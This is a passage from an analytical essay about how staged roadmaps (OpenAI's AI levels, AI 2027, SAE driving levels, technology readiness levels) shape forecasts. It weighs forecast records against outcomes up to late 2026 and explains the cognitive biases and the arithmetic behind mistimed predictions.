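OpenAI executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. They were right, since two months later the company released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. But OpenAI published no test for any of the levels. Fortune (2024) warned that the five tiers might make the company's progress towards AGI look systematic and based on measurement.

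### The dates that OpenAI added

OpenAI's leaders began setting dates for stages like these in 2025. In January Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, he expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. In October he announced the goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The next month, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast "very small discoveries" by AI in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

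| Stage | Published | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | 2025 | Missed |
| Systems that work out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Arrived |
| Very small discoveries | November 2025 | 2026 | Exceeded |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
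| More significant discoveries | November 2025 | 2028 or later | Arrived in 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |

OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was far too cautious. In September 2026 AI apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that formal validation of the result could take several years, but that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. If "2028 and beyond" meant January 2028 at the earliest, OpenAI expected to wait at least 26 months for a significant discovery and waited about 11, a schedule slippage of −58%. OpenAI had only been "pretty confident" of having such systems by 2028, which left room for an early arrival. But its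 forecast of very small discoveries in 2026 was still too low, because solving hundreds of important open problems is a larger achievement than that.

The verdict on agents in the workforce, from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), is less certain. Altman had written only that agents "may" arrive. By the end of 2025, programmers were already paying a lot for coding agents, but few companies outside software could point to a material change in their output.

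### What counted as a research intern?

When Altman announced the research intern as a target, he said OpenAI might fail completely. On 6 September 2026 the company reported that it had met the target on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that, "under human direction", can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Altman's announcement had included no test for whether the target was met, and OpenAI published the definition it applied in the same report as the result.

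That definition is so easy to satisfy that it is hard to imagine a useful coding agent that would have missed the target. A system that "can" do a task may still fail at it most of the time, and "under human direction" allows people to step in. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim, because human interns need help too.

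In November, OpenAI published a sequel with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

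The longest of these tasks would take one working day, while OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. Suppose a three-day project consists of three day-long tasks, and an agent has an independent 35% chance of finishing each one unaided. It would finish the whole project unaided 0.35³, or about 4%, of the time. It would succeed much more often if a researcher corrected its work after each day, which is presumably how OpenAI's staff use it.

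The success rate also depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those writing the code that runs finished models for users. The average can therefore rise just because researchers delegate different tasks. If they delegated only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring rose from 10% to 40%, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such changes could also lower the average, because according to the September report, researchers handed over longer and more complex work as the year went on.

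OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a survey of 101 people found that the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. In interviews, the researchers were less impressed by the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, although an agent helped produce important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

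Those complaints matter for the 2028 target. An intern carries out tasks that someone else has chosen, while a researcher must also decide which questions are worth asking. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Agents could therefore keep succeeding at longer and longer tasks without becoming automated researchers. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance AI, but again gives no pass mark, so in March 2028 the company may once more judge its own result.

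### Did the stages come in order?

Whether agents (Level 3 on OpenAI's ladder) arrived before innovators (Level 4) depends on how strictly one reads the levels. If an agent only has to take actions, agents came first. OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders on websites, 20 months before the apparent solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. But under a fuller description of Level 3, agents had to be able to spend several days acting on a user's behalf. By that standard, Level 4 arrived before Level 3 was complete.

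Level 4 arrived even earlier if narrow systems count. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's ladder doesn't specify how broad an ability must be, so it is unclear whether AlphaFold qualifies. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaFold is a superhuman narrow system, a rating that doesn't require it to be able to hold a conversation first.

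Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a formal proof. If a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one correct proof in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a proof checker can pick that proof out from the failures. Developers can also use the checker to train the system by rewarding it for correct proofs. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 500 attempts. An agent that places orders can't rely on repeated attempts in the same way, because each failure would be a wrong order.

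Even in mathematics, an unchecked argument can be wrong. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, with formal versions of many proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. They asked leading agents to conduct AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers call the findings tentative because the sample was small. They also acknowledge being known for a particular position on the subject, and they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it.

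Ease of verification can't explain every difference in how well agents do on different tasks. Engineers can test the code that runs finished models, yet agents fail at work on that code more often than at monitoring training runs, where success is partly a matter of judgement. How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how well agents will do it. A ladder that gives each system one number will hide this unevenness, and even on DeepMind's two axes, a 2026 model's general level depends on which tasks the scorer includes.

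### AI 2027

The most detailed dated roadmap for AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far surpassing humans in every field, by the end of that year. Those stages aren't due yet, but the scenario has many earlier milestones.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the milestones predicted for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that progress on the measurable milestones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

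| Milestone | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

AI 2027's forecast in the first row was far too high. The best score was 72% when the forecast was made, so it implied a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5. The qualitative predictions were more accurate, and most came true on time. For example, AI 2027 predicted that in 2025 personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and both happened.

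A pace of 65% means a schedule slippage of 54%, because 1 / 0.65 = 1.54. The forecast put full coding automation about 21 months after April 2025 and superintelligence about 32 months after. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which moves the dates to December 2027 and May 2029. At a 75% pace, they would be August 2027 and November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and they got a range from mid-2028 to mid-2030 when they included this slowdown at the 65% pace.

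All these dates are based on the assumption that the pace of the early milestones will carry over to the later ones. Among NASA's technologies, the time spent on early steps had little relation to the time spent on late ones. The gap between automated coding and superintelligence is also much less well understood than the gap between two benchmark scores, so accurate predictions for 2025 are weak evidence that the predictions for 2027 will be accurate.

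The grade depends on the scoring method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave a lower figure than the simple average of the individual predictions (75%) or the median (84%). They chose it because they considered it the better indicator. They also found an error in their original graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete. Progress has run at 1.04 times the pace of the curve they meant to draw but 0.66 times the pace of the one they published. A scorer should use the published curve, since that is the forecast people read.

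The scenario describes the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which statisticians call the mode, so missing its dates would not necessarily mean they were wrong about the odds. For example, someone might give 2027 a 25% chance, more than any other year, and still put a 60% chance on the event coming after 2028. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

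### Why most forecasters expected too little

*AI 2027* was unusual in overestimating how fast AI would progress. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
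|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

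Most forecasters had been less optimistic than Todd about both tests, so they missed by even more. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard until about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted that AI would succeed with open problems, a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

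Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it will reach 8, 16 and 32% over the next three periods, but someone who expects it to keep gaining two points each period would predict 6, 8 and 10%.

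The same habit can mislead forecasters near the top of a test, because scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%. This may be why respondents to a survey cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already above 70%. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

Todd's results are less independent than they look, because scores on mathematics and programming tests tend to rise together. The tests measure the same models, and developers use similar methods to train for both. Someone who bet on the slower trend in 2025 would have been wrong about every test for the same reason. The record shows that most people misjudged this period, but it is weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

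AI Forecast Ledger, a website that collects the "loudest" public predictions, reached almost the opposite verdict. By August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked only one as correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The loudest predictions are likely to be the boldest, and the website gives no credit for being nearly on time. It marked as a miss the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025. Narayanan later wrote in a note on AI progress that many companies and teams had by then more or less reached 100%.

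Todd also found AI company leaders slightly too optimistic. He concludes that a reader would have predicted well by taking "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months. That range allows for a slippage of up to one year, or 200% of the original forecast.

### Why driving forecasts missed in the other direction

Forecasters expected automated cars too soon and underestimated progress in AI models, partly because the two technologies need different levels of reliability. A model that rises from 40% to 94% on a mathematics test has made great progress. Carmakers, however, had to remove rare failures that would hardly affect a test score. A car that drove 99.99% of its miles without a serious error would still make more than one such error a year if it drove 12,000 miles annually.

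New models also reach users more easily than robotaxis do. OpenAI can release a model to customers around the world in a day, while a robotaxi company has to buy cars, map streets and get permission for each area. This helps explain why AI revenue grew faster than expected.

But much of the contrast comes from what people chose to predict. The driving forecasts mostly concerned vehicles on sale or in wide use, while many in Todd's review concerned test scores. Forecasts that AI would replace workers have been too early, like the ones about cars. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Altman's forecast about agents in the workforce was also premature, although AI's abilities grew quickly that year.

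The choice of forecasters also matters. Many of the self-driving forecasts came from companies that hoped to sell the cars, while most of the people Todd scored were outsiders. Company leaders in both fields tended to predict dates that were too early, but much less so in AI.

### Ability, use and effect

Kapoor and colleagues chart attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. They think too few people take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to change more slowly, which would limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may soon design drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients won't benefit sooner unless testing also gets faster.

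Forecasts of AI's economic effects have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most of the other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that daily life would still feel "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress.

AI use did not lag in the same way. Revenue reached the superforecasters' estimate months early, and Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Kapoor and colleagues' argument therefore fits the final effects better than adoption. Companies can quickly start paying for AI without reorganising enough to produce much more with it.

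Narayanan points out that companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers. These companies release new versions somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are better off. Anthropic rates its own research work on a scale of automation, and according to Narayanan, none of it had yet reached Level 5, the top level. He takes that level to mean full autonomy on a single task and doubts that reaching it would cause a sudden change, because people would still do the work that nobody can specify as a task.

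There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. The Rundown AI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

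If that acceleration extends to open-ended research, OpenAI could reach its 2028 target even though today's agents have poor judgement. Its Level 5 would require people to give AI systems authority as well as ability, because a business has to sign contracts, hold money and answer for its mistakes, and an AI system can't do any of these without that authority.

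## Do stages distort what people expect?

Stages probably distort forecasts, but the evidence is indirect. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the SAE levels or the technology readiness levels (TRLs) change people's estimates of when a technology will arrive. Critics of such scales rely mainly on expert judgement and argument. In psychology experiments on other topics, dividing the same question differently changed the probabilities or durations people gave. Those effects can make a forecast earlier or later, depending on how the forecaster uses the stages.

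### The Pentagon's experience with levels of autonomy

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, set up a task force to study drones and other unmanned vehicles. The resulting report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the Department of Defense stop using "levels of autonomy". After reviewing many studies of the levels that the department had paid for, the task force called the levels "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a developmental roadmap.

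It gave two reasons. First, most of the roadmaps drew on Sheridan's early work, which offered terms for describing how a person and a computer were sharing the work at a given moment in a mission, and planners had turned these descriptions into milestones. Second, planners had ignored later research showing that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and that people and computers divide each one differently as the mission goes on. A drone might follow its route unaided while a person decides what to photograph, so no single level describes the whole aircraft.

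According to the Defense Science Board, these roadmaps led engineers to add computer functions instead of working out which combination of people and machines would do the job best. The resulting designs were brittle, working in expected conditions but performing badly in unexpected ones, and they needed extra staff. The board also found that a single combat air patrol often needed 170 people to support it. But it traced this to demand rising from 20 round-the-clock patrols to 85, more than the system's designers had planned for, so the figure doesn't show that levels were to blame.

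The task force based its verdict on wide experience, but it did not compare programmes that used levels with similar programmes that didn't. Its complaint was mainly about design, and a roadmap can predict the right date even if it leads to a badly designed drone. Its most useful point for forecasters is that planners mistook descriptions of a moment for steps in development. If the stages aren't steps in development, reaching one is poor evidence about when the next will arrive.

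### Linear expectations about cars

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the SAE levels can confuse consumers, for example by leading them to expect technology to advance linearly. They cite *Talking about automated vehicles*, a critical reflection in which Hopkins and Schwanen (2021) argue that the levels have "performative effects", meaning they influence the development they are supposed to describe. It is therefore plausible that the levels lead people to expect linear progress, but nobody has measured this.

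European planners treated the levels as stages to pass through in order. The milestones in the EPoSS roadmap were exactly five years apart, which suggests that the planners thought of the stages as equal steps, though they may have chosen those years only because they were round numbers.

The numbered levels can't be the main reason people expected automated cars too soon, because the levels for cars date only from 2013 and 2014 and such forecasts are much older. General Motors showed visitors a future of self-driving cars in 1939. Jameson Wetmore, a technology researcher whom Agrawal and colleagues quote, noted that people in the 1960s, the 1980s and the late 1990s all thought the cars were 20 years away. The levels may have had more influence on the order in which people expected capabilities to arrive, since people could assume that Level 3 would come before Level 4 only once the levels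 had numbers.

The top of a scale can also attract forecasts, and SAE's Level 5 gave companies and journalists an obvious final goal to put a date on. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2018 that the industry might never reach it, because self-driving would always have some constraint. Driverless systems can be useful without reaching it. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway have run without drivers since 1987 because they have their own track. Asking where and in what weather vehicles will drive themselves is usually more informative than asking when they will reach Level 5. This is why the 2020 forecast that driverless taxis would spread region by region has held up well.

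Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes levels of automation for having only one dimension. He argues that they lead designers to assume more automation must mean less human control, although a camera can set its own focus and exposure while the photographer still decides what to photograph.

Stages that measure a single dimension hide progress in other directions. Carmakers have greatly improved their hands-off motorway assistants, but these are still at Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road, so a forecaster who tracked only the level would have recorded no progress.

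Canellas and Haga criticise the rule that manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed a system to do. As a result of this rule, under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a system designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even when it meets a road it can't handle, and a person using a Level 3 system is still the backup driver even after falling asleep. These rules make sense for dividing responsibility, but they mean that a level doesn't measure ability. Anyone who forecasts "Level 4 by 2030" should therefore add something that outsiders can check, such as 10,000 paid trips with nobody at the wheel.

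Canellas and Haga's wider case against the levels draws on fatal crashes and on decades of research into how people supervise machines. This evidence concerns whether drivers can safely supervise a Level 2 car, and it doesn't show that the levels make anyone's forecasts worse.

### The case for keeping the levels

Defenders of the SAE levels reply that the scale is sound and people misuse it. SAE International says the levels classify features without imposing requirements or implying any judgement about performance. Fernández Llorca acknowledges gaps, such as what should happen when a driver at Level 3 doesn't respond, but he calls the levels "a very solid basis" and would rather improve them than start again.

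Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, propose keeping the levels of driving automation as a scale of responsibility, partly because the law already relies on them. They think the levels are insufficient on their own, because one Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive at night while another can't, and one may be a unique research car while another carries paying passengers. They therefore add a short code for the operational design domain, covering the country, other road users, type of road, weather and light, speed, and any special requirements. They also add a readiness scale modelled on technology readiness levels (TRLs).

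With these additions, "Level 4 by 2030" might become "Level 4 on German motorways, by day and night, in rain but not snow, at up to 130 km/h, in regular service by 2030". The longer forecast is clumsy, but two people could agree on whether it had come true. It also separates the kind of product from its maturity, which a single level can't do.

The SAE scale works well enough for its stated purpose of dividing responsibility, but the critics are right that it makes a poor roadmap. SAE has always warned that the levels need not arrive in order, yet even Fernández Llorca called Level 3 a perhaps necessary step towards higher ones. If careful readers make this mistake despite the warning, a stronger warning probably won't prevent it, which weakens the argument that people merely misuse the levels.

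Researchers have collected some data on how people understand the levels. *Levels of what?* (2021) reports interviews with 20 people who had experienced systems at two levels on real roads. It used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does some of the work that participants attribute to the machine. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey comparing the SAE levels with categories written for consumers, which found that the new categories had mixed benefits. Both studies concern what people think a car can do now, and neither measured when people expected the next level to arrive.

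Researchers could test this directly by showing one group of forecasters the numbered levels and another group the same descriptions in random order without numbers, then asking both when each kind of car would go on sale. If the first group was more likely to put Level 3 before Level 4, the numbers would be distorting the forecasts. The same test would work for TRLs or for an AI company's ladder.

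### Probabilities drift towards equal shares

The best experimental evidence concerns partition dependence, in which people's probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people lean towards giving every listed possibility the same chance. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities, known as an ignorance prior, and adjust too little for what they know.

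Even a small change of wording can have this effect. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the weather forecast has to estimate the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week. They may think of two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and start from one half. If they are asked about the same event as "How likely is it that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday?", they may think of seven days and start from one seventh.

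Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested such pairs of questions in 2003. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. The table gives the original and repeat results for three of the four.

| What Fox and Rottenstreich measured | Wording that suggests two outcomes | Wording that suggests several | Replication |
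|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who gave all outcomes equal chances, on subjects they knew little about | 19% | 49% | Worked for two of three questions |
| Median probability that a job candidate would succeed, after reading part of a reference | 40% | 23% | Worked, with a weaker effect |
| Share of people who chose a risky bet | 23% | 11% | No consistent support |

In the other study, Fox and Rottenstreich checked whether the second wording simply makes people give lower numbers. This time they chose an event that covered more than half of the listed possibilities, so dividing the probability equally among the possibilities would give the event more than one half. The average estimate rose from 61% to 72%, as they had predicted, and this result also replicated.

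The original groups had only 20 to 74 people each, so it isn't surprising that some effects shrank. Ding and Feldman conclude that partition dependence is real but varies more with context than the first studies suggested. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but specialists in decision analysis still showed it.

A simple formula shows what this could do to a forecast about stages. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model in which a judged probability is a mixture of the person's evidence and a prior belief in equal shares. If the equal shares have weight w, and k of the n listed categories count as success, then:

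judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × k/n

In an invented example, a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that farm robots will work without supervision by 2035, but gives a 30% weight to splitting the probability equally among the listed outcomes. The forecaster's answer then depends on how many outcomes are listed.

| Possible answers | Categories without supervision | Judged probability |
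|---|---|---|
| Five levels, with one unsupervised level at the top | 1 of 5 | 13% |
| Yes or no | 1 of 2 | 22% |
| Five levels, with unsupervised work in one field, on one farm, or anywhere | 3 of 5 | 25% |

The forecaster has the same evidence in all three rows, yet whoever writes the scale can nearly double the forecast by dividing the advanced end more finely. This matters for AI ladders because they often have only one or two levels for existing systems and several for future ones. In July 2024, when OpenAI put itself at Level 1 of five, someone with no idea how fast AI would improve might have given an 80% chance to the four higher levels combined.

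Partition dependence should matter most when a survey lists the stages as possible answers and the respondents know little about the subject. It matters less when an engineer estimates how long one familiar test will take. Researchers can check for it by giving different groups different lists. If the respondents' estimated chance of unsupervised robots changes when the researchers merge two levels, the difference measures the effect of the list.

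### Listing the parts of a task

Dividing a task into parts has another effect on how long people expect it to take. People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans studied one possible cause, that people don't naturally think of all the parts of a complicated task. They asked people to estimate how long they would need for jobs such as holiday shopping or formatting a document, and had some of them consider the parts first. Those people gave longer, more accurate estimates. The effect was larger for more complicated tasks, which fits the idea that people had been forgetting parts.

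Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt found something similar in *Allocating time to future tasks* (2008). In each of three experiments, people allowed more total time for the parts of a task than for the whole task, which Forsyth and Burt named the segmentation effect. People rounding up the time for each part, for example from seven minutes to ten, probably doesn't explain the effect, because it remained in the third experiment, where participants marked their answers on a line instead of giving numbers.

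Constantinos Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported in 2014 that mentioning parts of a task can raise or lower people's estimates of how long it will take. Mentioning unusual parts that took a long time raised the estimates, while mentioning unusual parts that took little time lowered them. Mentioning typical parts made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of them.

These findings suggest that TRLs should lengthen a forecast more than the SAE levels do. A manager who goes through the TRLs has to think about laboratory tests, a prototype, qualification and a first mission, which are all part of the same project and take time. An inexperienced manager might otherwise forget the qualification tests. The SAE levels describe different products, so a forecaster who allows time for a Level 3 car before a robotaxi has added unnecessary work.

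AI ladders mostly list achievements and leave out the work between them. "Agents" and "innovators" are names for results, so a forecaster may overlook the data, computing power or reliability that each would require. A forecaster could benefit more from breaking one stage into its unsolved engineering problems than from going through all five.

Lengthening an estimate also only improves it if the original was too short. Estimates usually were too short for the tasks in the experiments and for automated cars. But most forecasters expected AI's results in mathematics to come later than they did, and encouraging them to think of more steps might have made their forecasts worse.

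Unpacking and partition dependence can therefore push the same person in opposite directions. Someone who reads a ladder as a list of jobs to complete is likely to expect the top stage later, but someone who reads it as a list of possible outcomes may give the top stage too high a chance, especially if that stage is unlikely. A survey that explains all the stages and then asks which one will be reached by a certain year could produce both effects, and nobody could tell from the answers which was larger.

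### When AI researchers answered two versions of a question

The most striking example from AI is in Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One randomly assigned group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could do so for every occupation. The table shows the year by which the researchers' combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

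| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These forecasts are out of date, because even the latest survey predates AI agents that write most of a company's code and systems that prove famous theorems. The gap between the columns is still informative, because random assignment should have made the two groups similar in knowledge and optimism.

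The answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier. The definition in the first question covered every task, and both questions were about what machines could do, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. Some respondents may still have thought of a task as short and separate, and of an occupation as also including judgement, responsibility and relationships with other people.

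Unpacking may explain part of the gap. Before respondents answered the question about all occupations, they estimated dates for several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. The group that answered about tasks had no such list. The occupations group was likely to give a late date for the whole set because they had just thought about the hardest case.

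The surveys don't prove this explanation, because the two versions differed in both the wording and the preceding questions. Researchers could test it more cleanly by asking everyone about occupations and having only half of them consider particular jobs first. The answer format mattered too, as respondents who gave a probability for a fixed year tended to imply later dates than those who gave a year for a fixed probability.

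Grace's surveys did not use a numbered ladder, so they are only indirect evidence about stages. They show that describing the top of a ladder differently could move experts' forecasts for it by decades. For example, OpenAI's Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organisation. Experts might give a much later date for it if first asked about the jobs of the organisation's lawyers, salespeople and managers.

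### Why the medians of stages don't add up

Even forecasters without any of these biases can go wrong when they combine stages. Forecasters often add up their estimates of the typical time for each stage. If these estimates are medians, meaning that a stage is as likely to take less time as more, the total is usually too short.

Suppose a technology has to go through three stages, one after another. The length of each stage follows a lognormal distribution with a median of two years and a log standard deviation of 1, so each stage has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 0.7 and 5.4 years. The lognormal is a common model for durations because it allows for a few very long delays and never gives a negative time. The durations are independent, so a delay in one stage doesn't make a delay in the next more likely.

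The three medians add up to six years. But the median of the total is about 7.9 years, and there is only about a one-in-three chance of finishing within six. The average is longer still:

average of one stage = 2 × exp(1²/2) ≈ 3.3 years

average of the total = 3 × 3.3 ≈ 9.9 years

The total is longer than six years because a stage with a median of two years can finish at most two years early but can easily finish five years late. If the three stages take one, two and nine years, the total is 12 years, even though one stage was quick and another took its median time. With three stages, there is a good chance that at least one will be very slow.

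Adding up the most likely durations is even worse. The most likely duration of each stage, the peak of its distribution, is only 0.74 years, so three stages add up to 2.2 years. A scenario in which every stage takes its most likely time can therefore seem reasonable at each step and still describe a very fast outcome overall.

The error grows with the uncertainty about how long each stage will take. If the log standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the median of the total would be about 6.5 years, and adding the medians would underestimate it by only about half a year. Adding medians is therefore fairly safe for routine work but misleading for new technology, where the uncertainty is larger.

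The result also depends on how the stages fit together.

| How the three stages combine | Median time to finish |
|---|---|
| One after another, with independent durations | 7.9 years |
| One after another, all fast or slow to the same degree | 6.0 years |
| One after another, but developers skip the second stage | 4.9 years |
| All at the same time, with independent durations | 4.5 years |

Adding the stages' medians gives the right overall median only in the second row, where a project that takes twice as long as expected on one stage takes twice as long on all of them. NASA's technologies were somewhere between the first two rows, because the durations of early steps were closely related to each other but hardly at all to those of late steps. The average total is 9.9 years in both rows, but an extreme delay is more likely in the second because no quick stage makes up for a slow one. A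 project in that row has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 21 years.

The last two rows show how a forecaster can correct too far. Raising the estimate from six years to eight because forecasts tend to be too short would be a mistake if a company can skip a stage, as robotaxi developers skipped Level 3, or if several teams can work on different stages at once. A forecaster should work out which stages have to happen, and in what order, before adding time.

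Listing the stages can lengthen people's estimates, which partly offsets the error from adding medians. In the first row, this segmentation effect would have to lengthen the estimates by about a third, from 6 years to 7.9, for the total to match the correct median. A forecaster would do better to give a range for each stage than to rely on the two errors cancelling out. A computer can then draw thousands of sets of random durations from those ranges, add up each set and report how often the total falls before a given date.

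### The first-step fallacy

This arithmetic works only if each stage brings the final one closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, questioned that assumption in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The first-step fallacy is to treat an early success as evidence that more work of the same kind will eventually reach a distant goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

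Numbered levels can suggest steady progress towards a goal even when the current approach won't reach it, because a technology at Level 2 of five seems to be two-fifths of the way there. In automated driving, someone reasoning this way would have favoured carmakers with millions of Level 2 cars on the road over Waymo, which reached Level 4 without selling cars.

Dreyfus's argument shows that one inference is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. He was also too dismissive of some early steps. In 1965 he mocked the weakness of chess programs, and two years later he lost to one. Developers of language models also got much further with one approach than many sceptics expected. Within four years, larger models and more training took AI from holding conversations to solving open problems in mathematics, so ChatGPT was a real step towards a goal that had seemed remote.

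Whether reaching the first stage helps predict later progress depends on the obstacles that remain. A forecaster can list them before a project reaches that stage and check the list again afterwards. For IBM's quantum processors, the error rate would have been first on the list, and IBM did not remove that obstacle by adding qubits on schedule.

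## What happens when a law takes a level as its trigger?

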